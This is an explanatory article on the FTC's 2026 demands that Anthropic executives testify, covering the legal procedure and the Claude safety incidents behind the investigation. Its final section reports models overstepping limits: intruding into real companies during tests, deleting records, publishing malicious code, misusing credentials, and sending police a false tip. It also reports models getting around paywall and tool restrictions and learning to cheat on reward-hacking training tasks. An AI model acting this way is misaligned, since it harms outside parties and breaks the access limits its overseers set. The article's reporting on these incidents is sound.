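# The FTC's demand for testimony from Anthropic executives (October 2026)

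## The investigation and the demand of 26 October 2026

On 26 October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded that executives of the AI developer Anthropic testify in an investigation of possible harm to consumers. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands to the news site Axios (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). The spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had also received demands to testify, but did not say which Anthropic executives the FTC wants to question, when it wants to question them, or which other companies are involved.

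The FTC uses demands like these to gather evidence before it decides whether to sue. An investigation does not mean the agency has found wrongdoing, and it can close one without suing anyone.

### The agency, the law and the companies

The FTC, chaired by Andrew Ferguson, enforces US consumer protection law and, together with the Justice Department, competition law. It does not license AI models and has no general mandate over AI safety. Its consumer protection authority rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably, on a point that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

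Anthropic is based in San Francisco and makes Claude, a family of AI models used as a chatbot and by businesses for work such as writing software. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, founded it with five other people. On the day of the FTC's demands, the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as a company must before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic describes itself in the filing as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. Safety is therefore part of the company's public image, which is relevant to the FTC because consumer protection law deals largely with how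 companies present themselves.

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, makes ChatGPT. Both companies also offer agents, AI systems that act on a computer by themselves, such as by running code or using websites. According to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026), each company has reported incidents in which its agents escaped a testing environment and carried out cyberattacks.

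### From summer to 30 September

The New York Post broke the news of the investigation on 30 September 2026. An FTC spokesperson confirmed it on the record the same day to the Associated Press, declining to say more (*FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026), and to Axios (Walker, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, 2026). Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) cites an unnamed senior FTC official, and ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) cites an unnamed source familiar with the matter.

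This difference hardly matters for the existence of the investigation, which the spokesperson confirmed, but it matters more for what the FTC intended to do next. The plan to issue formal demands for information and compel testimony from executives was reported by Reuters, citing an unnamed official, and by the New York Post, whose account Walker relayed. No one at the agency had yet confirmed the plan under their own name.

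Reporters also dated the start of the investigation differently. CBS News reported that the FTC opened it in the summer. The New York Post, as relayed by the Associated Press, said it had been under way for months, while Walker wrote that it had been under way for weeks. But Walker added that it began before OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of their sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. That disclosure came on 21 July, ten weeks before the news of the investigation. The three accounts are consistent if the FTC opened the investigation in June or in the first three weeks of July.

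The Hugging Face breach apparently did not prompt the investigation. Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that it began before the OpenAI model went rogue. The official who spoke to Reuters said only that Ferguson had concerns about the companies before the attack, and that the attack made the matter more urgent. Having concerns is not the same as opening an investigation, and an agency has an interest in seeming to have acted before the headlines. In these reports, the FTC does not say when it opened the investigation or what first drew its staff's attention.

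The disclosure came one day after technology executives signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House. In *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, Ruberry (2026) called the investigation the first major US regulatory action to follow the reports of rogue AI.

A week before the news broke, Ferguson suggested that developers should be liable for any harm if they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that end in hacks, Reuters reported. According to Walker, Ferguson had also accused AI firms of trying to panic Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat", meaning rules that would keep smaller competitors from catching up. These positions are compatible, since a regulator may think that companies exaggerate the danger of AI in general and still want to hold them responsible for what their own products do.

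### The document demands of 14 October

On 14 October, two weeks after the confirmation, the FTC began to compel answers by sending civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI, as Curi reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). A civil investigative demand is a compulsory order to hand over documents, answer questions or testify, and the press often calls it a subpoena. Each demand was more than 50 pages long.

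The contents of the FTC's demands are known only at second hand. One person familiar with the matter, whom Curi did not name, said the agency wants documents about security incidents and the companies' safeguards, as well as their marketing materials and documents detailing their privacy policies. A spokesperson then confirmed the existence of the demands for CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) and said they were meant to gather information about potential consumer protection violations, but declined further comment. CBS News credited Axios for the contents, so the widely reported list seems to go back to one unnamed person. Curi repeated it on 26 October without citing a second source.

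The reported list is at least plausible for an inquiry under Section 5. Marketing materials and privacy policies record what a company told the public, while files on incidents and safeguards record what happened and what the company did to prevent it. FTC staff with both can compare them, which is how investigators would normally look for deception. This is an inference from the list, and the FTC has not identified any statement by Anthropic or OpenAI that it considers misleading. The agency's powers also extend beyond safety. As Curi pointed out, unfair or deceptive conduct can include how a company charges for its services.

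On 14 October, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. The suit shows what such a case can look like, but it is separate from the FTC's investigation, and Anthropic is not a defendant.

The public description of the inquiry also shifted slightly. On 30 September reporters wrote of dangers or risks that AI might pose to consumers, but by 15 October the phrase was potential consumer protection violations. Both are paraphrases, and the change may only be in wording. Still, the later phrase is closer to what the FTC can act on, because a dangerous product does not break Section 5 unless its maker has also deceived consumers or injured them in a way that meets the test for unfairness.

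In its S-1, Anthropic lists the subjects of the FTC's inquiry as consumer protection, privacy, data protection, product safety and security. Most of these legal topics correspond to documents on Axios's list. The privacy policies belong under privacy and data protection, and the incident and safeguard files under product safety and security. Anthropic does not list marketing separately, but consumer protection would ordinarily cover it. This overlap gives the unnamed source's account some support, because Anthropic has seen the demand and faces legal liability for what it tells investors. It does not confirm the individual requests. Curi reported that Anthropic also told investors the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

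### The demands for testimony

Curi described the demands of 26 October as an escalation. They go beyond a request for documents because executives must now answer questions in person and under oath. But sources had already said that the FTC would take this step. The official who spoke to Reuters on 30 September said that the agency would compel testimony from executives, and named Anthropic and OpenAI. On 15 October Curi's source repeated that the agency planned to make top AI executives testify about their products.

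Anthropic is the only company that the FTC has named as a recipient of testimony demands, but according to the spokesperson, it is not the only recipient. OpenAI is the obvious guess, since it was the only other AI company to receive a document demand earlier in the month, but the spokesperson did not confirm it. Curi wrote of individuals at other "AI companies". Read literally, the plural would mean that someone at a company besides Anthropic and OpenAI has also received a demand, but a reporter's paraphrase is weak evidence for that.

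The FTC also has not explained why its spokesperson named Anthropic but withheld the other companies' names. Axios may have learned of the Anthropic demands first and asked about them, or the agency may have wanted Anthropic's name in the news. Curi interpreted the focus on Anthropic as apparent support for a warning in the S-1 about disproportionate government scrutiny, but the FTC did not say this.

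The date has drawn attention because of the share sale. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on Anthropic's public filing more than an hour before the Axios story appeared. The order of publication does not show whether the FTC sent its demands before or after the filing, or whether it chose the day with the filing in mind.

### METR and other third parties

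The FTC also plans to demand information and testimony from METR, according to the official who spoke to Reuters. METR is a nonprofit research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, sometimes with the cooperation of their developers. Reuters grouped it with top AI developers, although its work is evaluation. Capelouto and Gold called it a prominent safety watchdog and reported that the FTC was investigating it along with the labs.

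Curi's source gave a different description on 15 October, saying that demands would go to third-party AI organizations later. If METR is one of these, its role may be closer to that of a witness. The FTC can send a civil investigative demand to anyone who may hold relevant evidence, even if it doesn't suspect them of anything. An outside evaluator's test results would let staff check a developer's account of its own models. None of the officials quoted in these reports explained what the FTC wants from METR, so METR's role in the investigation is unclear.

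On 26 October Curi again reported that demands to more organizations would follow, this time attributing it to the FTC. None of the October reports names METR as a recipient.

### What is confirmed, reported and unknown

Some facts about the investigation are better sourced than others. In the table, "on the record" means that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the fact to a named news organization.

| Point | Standing | Basis |
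|---|---|---|
| The FTC is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies | On the record | Spokesperson to the Associated Press and to Axios |
| The FTC issued civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI in October | On the record | Spokesperson to CBS News |
| The FTC sent demands for Anthropic executives to testify | On the record | Spokesperson to Axios |
| People at other AI companies received demands to testify | On the record, but without names | Spokesperson to Axios |
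| The contents of the document demands | Unnamed source | One person familiar with the matter, in Curi's report of 15 October; Anthropic's S-1 is broadly consistent |
| The FTC plans to send demands to METR | Unnamed source | Senior FTC official, in Reuters |
| Ferguson had concerns about the companies before the Hugging Face breach | Unnamed source | Senior FTC official, in Reuters |
| Which executives must testify, and when | Unknown | The spokesperson gave no names or dates |
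| Which other companies' people must testify | Unknown | The spokesperson gave no names |
| Whether METR has received a demand | Unknown | Officials spoke only of a plan |
| Which statements or practices the FTC suspects of breaking the law | Unknown | The FTC has described the subject only in general terms |

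## What a demand for testimony obliges a company to do

An executive who receives a civil investigative demand for testimony must appear at a closed hearing, take an oath and answer questions from FTC staff, unless the agency withdraws or narrows the demand. The demand does not oblige the company to change its products. A senior FTC official told the New York Post in September that the agency was not asking AI companies to stop or change anything while it investigates, according to 杨's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (*美FTC被曝加大对Anthropic、OpenAI等AI巨头调查力度，官员称不会妨碍AI主导地位*).

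### The legal basis

Section 20 of the FTC Act, in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, lets the FTC compel testimony in consumer protection investigations. The FTC needs only reason to believe that the recipient may have relevant information, so a demand for an executive's testimony is not an accusation against the executive. The agency can send a demand only before it starts a formal case.

Each demand must describe the conduct under investigation and cite the legal provision at issue. A demand for testimony must also give the date, time and place of the hearing and name the investigator who will conduct it. Anthropic's executives should therefore have the details that the FTC's spokesperson withheld from Axios, although the description of the conduct may be general.

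The FTC's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nonadjudicative Procedures* (2023), make the civil investigative demand the only compulsory order the agency may use to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. So "subpoena" is, strictly speaking, the wrong word for what Anthropic received. The FTC uses subpoenas in other matters, such as competition investigations, and a witness under subpoena has slightly weaker rights.

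### Interviews, depositions, Congress and Section 6(b) studies

FTC staff can also ask for information without compelling it. Antitrust magazine (2017) reported that most targets of a consumer protection investigation first learn of it from a civil investigative demand or from an "access letter", which requests documents and information. Unlike an executive who receives a civil investigative demand, one whom staff invite to a voluntary interview can decline or agree to discuss only some topics.

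A deposition resembles an FTC hearing in that the witness testifies under oath while a stenographer records the answers, but it takes place after someone has sued. Lawyers for both sides attend and may question the witness, a judge can settle disputes, and federal court rules normally limit questioning to one day of seven hours. At an FTC hearing, only the agency's staff ask questions, and neither the statute nor the agency's rules limit the hours. Congressional committees, by contrast, question witnesses to inform legislation or oversee the government, usually in public.

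Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets the FTC order a company to file written reports about its business for a study, even if the agency does not suspect the company of wrongdoing. In September 2025 the FTC used this power to order seven companies, including OpenAI but not Anthropic, to report on how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions and how those chatbots affect children and teenagers.

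In January 2024, the FTC sent Section 6(b) orders to Anthropic, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI as part of a study of investments and partnerships between AI developers and cloud computing companies. It gave the companies 45 days to provide their agreements, the reasons behind each deal and an analysis of the effects on competition, but did not require any executive to testify.

The FTC may use companies' answers to a study to decide whom to investigate, but its rules do not allow it to use study orders to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. By choosing civil investigative demands in October 2026, the FTC indicated that it was looking for possible violations of the law and not only studying the industry.

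### The resolution that authorizes compulsory process

An FTC commissioner must sign each civil investigative demand, acting under a resolution in which the commissioners as a body have authorized compulsory process, the general term for such orders. The Commission cannot delegate the signature to staff or anyone else.

A resolution may cover one investigation or a whole subject. The Commission approved a resolution on AI by a 3–0 vote on 21 November 2023, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC authorizes use of compulsory process in artificial intelligence investigations* (2023). The FTC says it applies to nonpublic investigations of products and services that use AI, claim to be produced using AI, or claim to detect its use. Claude clearly falls within that subject. The resolution lasts ten years, so it was still in force in October 2026.

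The public doesn't know whether the FTC relied on that resolution. If it did, Ferguson or any other commissioner could have signed the demands to Anthropic's executives without a new vote. The Commission may instead have adopted a narrower resolution for this investigation. Anthropic probably knows which resolution the FTC used, because the FTC's rules allow the agency to notify a company of an investigation's purpose by giving it a copy of the resolution.

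### Service, the meeting with staff and the petition to quash

The deadlines run from service, the formal delivery of the demand. The FTC can serve an executive in person, or by registered or certified mail to their home or place of business. It can serve a company by delivering the demand to an executive officer, an authorized agent or the principal office, or by mailing it to that office. Curi reported that the FTC sent the testimony demands on Monday 26 October, but the executives may have received them later.

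The recipient must then meet FTC staff, in person or by telephone, within 14 days of receiving the demand or before the deadline for a petition to quash, whichever comes first. The Commission will not consider a petition from a recipient who skipped this meeting. Except in extraordinary circumstances, it will consider only objections that the recipient raised there. An FTC official can excuse a recipient from the meeting in writing or postpone it by up to 30 days.

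Much of the bargaining takes place at this stage. The FTC said in guidance to recipients that its staff routinely work with them to narrow or defer requests, and that parties generally cooperate. Senior officials can change the terms of compliance and extend deadlines. The FTC later amended its rules to give the same authority to its chief technology officer, who might be a good person to consult in a dispute about AI systems. A company facing a demand for testimony would most obviously negotiate the date, the topics and whether a different executive could answer the questions.

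A recipient who cannot reach agreement may file a petition to quash, asking the Commission to withdraw or limit the demand. The petition is due within 20 days of service, or before the return date (the date for compliance) if that comes sooner. It must set out every factual and legal objection in no more than 5,000 words, and the recipient's lawyer must sign a statement that the two sides tried in good faith to settle the matter. FTC staff may send the Commission a response to the petition without giving the recipient a copy. The Commission rules within 40 days.

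Filing a petition suspends the deadline only for the disputed parts of the demand. It also makes the dispute public, because the FTC puts petitions and its rulings on the public record, except for information it grants confidential treatment. Petitioners commonly attach the demand itself. A petition from Anthropic could therefore reveal details that are still unknown, including which practices the FTC suspects, which executives it wants to hear from and which resolution it used. Anthropic is trying to sell shares, which gives it a reason to avoid that publicity.

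### The deadlines set against the share sale

The real service and return dates are not public. The table shows what the rules would require if the FTC served the document demand on 14 October and the testimony demands on 26 October, and if staff granted no extensions.

| Step | Document demand | Testimony demands |
|---|---|---|
| Service (assumed) | 14 October | 26 October |
| Last day to meet FTC staff | 28 October | 9 November |
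| Last day to file a petition to quash | 3 November | 15 November, a Sunday |
| Last day for the Commission to rule, if the recipient filed on the last day | 13 December | 25 December |

The FTC normally moves a deadline that falls on a weekend to the next business day, which would give Anthropic's executives until Monday 16 November to file a petition. Anthropic and its banks were due to set the price investors would pay for its shares two days later, on 18 November. A petition filed on the last day could have put the demand on the public record just as investors were making their final decisions, and the Commission would not have had to rule until more than a month after the pricing.

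On these dates, the executives had good reason to ask for more time, because an extension would have preserved their right to object without a public filing during the share sale. FTC officials can grant extensions, but there is no public evidence that the executives asked for one. If the return date was before 15 November, the deadline for a petition would also have been earlier.

### At the investigational hearing

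Testimony under a civil investigative demand takes place at an investigational hearing, without a judge. An FTC employee called the hearing official puts the witness under oath and asks the questions, and a stenographer records the answers. The witness's lawyer and other FTC staff may attend, but anyone else needs the consent of both the hearing official and the witness. Anthropic therefore could not insist on sending an observer to an executive's hearing, although its lawyers could attend if they also represented the executive.

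The hearing must take place in a federal court district where the witness lives, is present or does business, unless the witness and the investigator agree on another location. Anthropic is based in San Francisco, so for most of its executives that probably means northern California. The FTC pays witnesses the same fees and mileage that federal court witnesses receive.

In a consumer protection investigation, a witness's lawyer may give confidential advice about any question, whether or not the witness asks for it. A lawyer for someone testifying under an FTC subpoena may not confer with the witness while a question is pending, except about privilege and similar protections. Objections at a consumer protection hearing must be brief and go on the record, and the witness still has to answer after most of them. The lawyer may only tell the witness not to answer if the answer would reveal information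 that the law allows the witness to withhold.

The most common ground for refusing to answer is attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential legal advice. If FTC staff asked an Anthropic executive about one of the incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests, the executive could refuse to reveal what the company's lawyers advised afterwards, but could not use the privilege to withhold what happened, when managers learned of it or what they decided to tell customers. The executive also could not refuse merely because an answer would embarrass the company or interest its competitors.

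A witness may also invoke the Fifth Amendment, the constitutional right not to give testimony that could help convict oneself of a crime. This right protects individuals, so Anthropic itself cannot invoke it. Section 5 is a civil law, and no official has publicly accused an Anthropic executive of a crime. But according to 杨, President Trump suggested in a September television interview that the government would quickly refer violations to the Justice Department and that companies might face legal liability for hacking by rogue AI agents. A cautious lawyer would consider that before letting a client answer detailed questions about such an incident.

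If a witness invokes the Fifth Amendment, the FTC can compel the testimony and grant immunity if the Attorney General approves. Prosecutors then cannot use the compelled answers, or evidence derived from them, against the witness in a criminal case, except to prosecute offenses such as perjury.

Staff may adjourn a hearing after an objection and recall the witness later. The witness then has five days from written notice to challenge the new session. At the end of the questioning, the witness or the lawyer may ask to clarify answers, and the hearing official would ordinarily agree. The witness can later read the transcript and request changes, but must give reasons for them. The hearing official records the changes and the reasons, and the original answers stay on the record.

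### Named executives and company representatives

The FTC can obtain testimony from a company in two ways. It can name an individual, who must appear personally and testify from their own knowledge. Or it can address the demand to the company and describe the topics it wants to cover, and the company chooses one or more people to testify on its behalf.

A representative chosen by the company must prepare more than a named executive. The representative must testify about everything on the listed topics that the company knows or could reasonably find out, and the answers bind the company. A named executive can answer "I was not involved," but a representative who was not involved should have asked the colleagues who were. The company can, however, choose someone who is well informed and used to careful questioning.

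Investigators who want a company's official account of its testing procedures would probably ask for a representative. They would name the chief executive if they wanted to know what that person knew when approving a public statement about safety. Executives' testimony can be useful even when documents are available because, according to Antitrust magazine, FTC staff are more willing to accept facts from a business executive than from a company's outside lawyers. The magazine also found that staff trust documents from the ordinary course of business more than what people tell them.

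The public reports do not show whether the FTC named individual executives or let Anthropic choose who would testify. Curi wrote about demands for executives to testify and said "individuals" at other companies had received them, which suggests that the FTC named people. But a company may choose executives as its representatives, so the same words could loosely describe a demand addressed to Anthropic.

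### Who can see the testimony

FTC investigations are generally nonpublic, though the agency's spokesperson has confirmed this one. An FTC employee designated as custodian takes charge of transcripts and documents and is responsible for how the agency uses them. Under the FTC Act, outsiders generally cannot see this material without the consent of the person who supplied it, and the public cannot obtain it through a freedom of information request.

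Despite these protections, the FTC can share testimony with other law enforcement agencies that promise to keep it confidential, and it cannot use the confidentiality rules to withhold testimony from Congress. If it sues, it can use the testimony as evidence, and parts may become public. The restrictions apply to the government, not the witness. A witness can normally buy a copy of the transcript, but the FTC may, for good cause, let the witness inspect it but not have a copy.

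### Enforcement by a federal court

If someone ignores a civil investigative demand, the FTC has to ask a federal district court to order them to comply, because it cannot punish them itself. A witness who disobeys the court's order is in contempt of court and faces penalties from the judge. The FTC can use the same procedure against a witness who attends but refuses to answer a question.

Courts apply a test that comes from *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), in which the Supreme Court upheld an FTC demand for reports from salt producers. According to The Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, a court asks whether the inquiry is within the agency's authority, whether the demand is too indefinite, and whether the information is reasonably relevant. The court does not decide whether the company broke the law. In *Morton Salt* the justices compared the agency to a grand jury,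 which may investigate on suspicion alone or just to make sure that nobody is breaking the law.

Later decisions did little to make such demands easier to challenge. In *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., called the judge's role "strictly limited". A judge may refuse to enforce a demand as unduly burdensome only if complying with it threatens to disrupt or seriously hinder the company's normal operations. A few days of an executive's time would rarely meet that standard. The weeks before a share sale are a bad time for a chief executive to be preparing for a hearing, but that is a better argument for postponing the testimony than for quashing the demand.

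A company would have similar difficulty arguing that the demand is irrelevant. Courts judge relevance by the purpose stated in the Commission's resolution, and the agency does not have to settle on a theory of the case before it has the evidence. If the FTC used a resolution as broad as its 2023 one on AI, Anthropic would find it hard to exclude questions about Claude's safety testing or marketing. A claim that the FTC is retaliating against Anthropic for its speech would raise different constitutional issues.

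The FTC's figures are consistent with this picture, though they are old. In the three years to about July 2018, the agency went to court 12 times to enforce subpoenas and civil investigative demands. Eleven of those actions had ended, all in either a court order to comply or a settlement after the recipient complied. But the FTC chose which disputes to take to court, and by its account the recipients had missed deadlines, cooperated only in part or failed to respond. That makes the figures a poor guide to how a large company that cooperated on most points and contested a few would fare. Such a company would be more likely to settle its differences with FTC staff, and the dispute would not appear in these figures.

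### Developments since 26 October

News outlets appear to have reported no petition to quash, completed hearing or enforcement action over the testimony demands between 26 October and early December 2026. Neither the FTC nor Anthropic seems to have publicly identified a witness.

This silence is weak evidence of what has happened. Hearings are closed, so an executive could have testified without any announcement. Staff and Anthropic's lawyers could also have agreed to postpone the testimony until after the share sale. A petition would appear in the FTC's public records, but reporters might not notice it at once. The FTC's rules even provide for cases in which nobody tells the company that the investigation is over. The company no longer has to preserve evidence for the FTC's demand 12 months after staff's last written communication.

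## The safety incidents behind the investigation

A safety incident is an event in which an AI model takes harmful or unauthorized action in the real world, whether in testing or in use. Between 30 July and 25 October 2026, a series of such incidents involving Claude became public. The FTC has not said which it is examining. They probably became public too late to have prompted the investigation, but they are the obvious subject of the agency's reported requests for files on security incidents.

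### Tests, ordinary use and misuse

Responsibility for an incident depends partly on who set the task and whether anyone intended the harm. In a testing incident, the developer or an outside evaluator gives the model a task, often with safeguards switched off to measure what it can do, and the model goes beyond what the testers authorized. In ordinary use, a model can also exceed its authority by doing something its user did not ask for. In misuse, a person deliberately uses the model to cause harm. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes such a case, which the company says it detected and stopped.

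Nobody appears to have wanted Claude to harm outsiders in the 2026 incidents. As far as Anthropic has disclosed, the incidents happened during tests or the company's own work, not while a customer was using Claude. Whether they could still count as consumer injury is a legal question.

### Four intrusions during cybersecurity tests

Anthropic found the most serious incidents by searching its own records. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic began checking transcripts of its cybersecurity tests for signs that Claude had reached the internet. It stopped all such tests the same day and found three intrusions the next day. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the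 break-ins.

That search missed a batch of transcripts. In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth intrusion, from January. It disclosed the intrusion on 9 September in an alignment assessment, a study of whether the models had behaved as intended. It also searched about 481 million transcripts and reported no other case of similar or worse severity.

All four intrusions happened in exercises built by one outside firm, Irregular. In each exercise, the model had to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access and set no limits on where it could search. A configuration mistake had left a connection open, so the models did not have to break out of anything, although news reports often describe such models as escaping.

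Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In four runs, it took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to Anthropic's September assessment, it also deleted records. In every run, the model's written reasoning at some point identified the company as real, but the model continued.

Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code on PyPI, a public repository from which programmers install software. Its efforts to get the account it needed included trying to use other people's payment credentials and looking for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number. PyPI removed the code within about an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that deliberately install new packages to check them for malware. One of those systems leaked its credentials, which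 the model used to enter its owner's live database.

An unreleased Anthropic research model lost access to its assigned target when the machine shut down on schedule. It searched the internet for the target, scanned roughly 9,000 other systems and broke into one company's systems. It stopped after it identified the company as real.

The intrusion in January involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to the security site OffSeq, the model gained administrator access to a third party's system, changed account settings and read personal information about at least one person. The trade publication SecurityWeek reported that the model treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning, and raised the possibility that they belonged to an unrelated party in 1%. Anthropic is less concerned about this case than the others, largely because the model repeatedly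 tried to abandon the task once its target was unreachable.

### Anthropic's change of explanation

In July, Anthropic considered the intrusions closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It argued that Claude had been told it was offline and so had some reason to think real systems were simulated. In September, the company withdrew much of that explanation. Besides the open connection, it now blamed two faults in the models: "biased reasoning", meaning they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and "recklessness", meaning they kept pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

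The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of technical output from the incident, without the surrounding context, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgment in about 1% of its steps. It seems to have been able to read the signs correctly, but rarely did so while working on the task.

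Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. When it added signs of a real system just before the model committed to its plan, the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. Only an explicit statement that it was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the code by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

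These experiments are more informative than the model's own account of what it believed, which Anthropic had relied on in July, but they have weaknesses. Anthropic was studying its own product, used AI models to grade many of the results, and could not perfectly recreate the original conditions. Its attempts to read Mythos 5's internal state gave only weak evidence that the model doubted its own statements. The company found no sign that any of the models tried to hide its actions, pursued a goal beyond the assigned task, or coordinated with other agents.

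The research model's decision to stop, which Anthropic cited in July as a reason for cautious optimism about newer models, now looks less reassuring. When researchers replayed the transcript from the point where the model recognized the company, it backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of cases.

Anthropic's pre-release checks had not detected misalignment this severe. In a later simulation based on the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said that the safeguards on its released products would have blocked the three intrusions it studied in depth, and that such behavior was unlikely in ordinary use. These assurances are reasons to be careful about applying the test results to customers, but they come from the company itself.

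METR agreed to investigate all four cases independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and Anthropic employees. That access might explain the FTC's reported interest in METR.

### The pause in some training

On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that the company had paused some reinforcement learning for several weeks. In this type of training, a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. The pause applied only to higher-risk tasks for models not yet released. Most of the training had resumed by the time of the announcement, but some high-risk tasks remained on hold until staff could review them or deploy an improved monitor.

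The pause was therefore narrower than some summaries suggest. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the intergovernmental organization's incident monitor, refers to a temporary halt in AI training, which could be read as a halt to all training. Anthropic also paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, both the tests it ran itself and those run by outside partners. It restarted them with new controls, including software that blocks a model's attempt to leave a test environment and alerts a human.

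This freeze was separate from an earlier one. In April, before Anthropic knew of any of the intrusions, it stopped changing its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month. It had found that models could earn rewards on some tasks by cheating, and that its reviewers could not keep up with the number of new tasks. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for various problems.

Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks contributed to the intrusions. To test this, it trained a model on 80 tasks that rewarded cheating or made it possible, and the model attacked outside systems in simulations. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree in those simulations. The results support the view that such training can produce this behavior, but the September assessment found no single root cause for what Mythos 5 did.

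The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in its August Risk Report, citing the incidents. Anthropic said that the increase reflected uncertainty and that its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low".

### The UK government's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported another incident on 4 August. It had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, again with cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organizations.

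In this case, AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its standard practice at the time, so an accidental connection cannot explain what happened. This makes it harder to extend the July account of the four intrusions, which emphasized a configuration mistake, to the model's behavior in general. Anthropic published its assessment on 23 October, three days before the FTC demanded testimony from its executives.

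### The police tip and the government websites

The incidents Anthropic disclosed in October were less technical and, by its account, much less serious. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, sorts them into four groups. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction on data that required a fee or an access token, or used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool.

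Some of these cases involved websites of U.S. federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but did not name the agencies, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It said the cases had minimal real-world impact, which outsiders cannot easily check without knowing which agencies were involved.

One agency, the Philadelphia Police Department, identified itself on 9 October, saying that an Anthropic model had sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide through its public website. "I may have information regarding this case," the model wrote, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that the model posed as a person with knowledge of the killing. The tip closely fits Anthropic's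 category of sensitive forms, which would mean it came from a test or internal use.

The police received the tip on 18 July. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026), which draws on other outlets' reports, says that Anthropic did not discover it for more than two months. Anthropic notified the department on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), and police officials later met its representatives. The tip does not seem to have diverted police resources. Going by these dates, the large search that Anthropic described on 9 September had not found the tip, perhaps because the transcript was not among those the company searched. Mitchell wrote on 10 October that the public did not yet know which model was involved.

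### The Georgia voter counts

On 25 October, the day before the FTC demanded testimony, Axios reported that Claude had collected voter data from the state of Georgia without human authorization. Anthropic staff were using the model to gather public data for an internal statistics project. Without being asked, it requested a token, a kind of digital pass, to query a dashboard of information normally available for a fee. According to an Anthropic spokesperson cited in *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* (Curi and Isenstadt, 2026), the company had since taken steps to block such actions.

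Claude obtained only aggregate counts. *Artificial intelligence bot accesses Georgia voting data* (Wickert and Groves, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude did not enter the voter registration system, change voting records or obtain any individual's record. *Claude AI accessed publicly available Georgia voter data, Anthropic confirms* (Compton, 2026) reports that state officials also said the model had not accessed voter files or the registration system. The incident therefore raises the question of whether Claude respects access limits, but there is no evidence that it exposed any voter's information.

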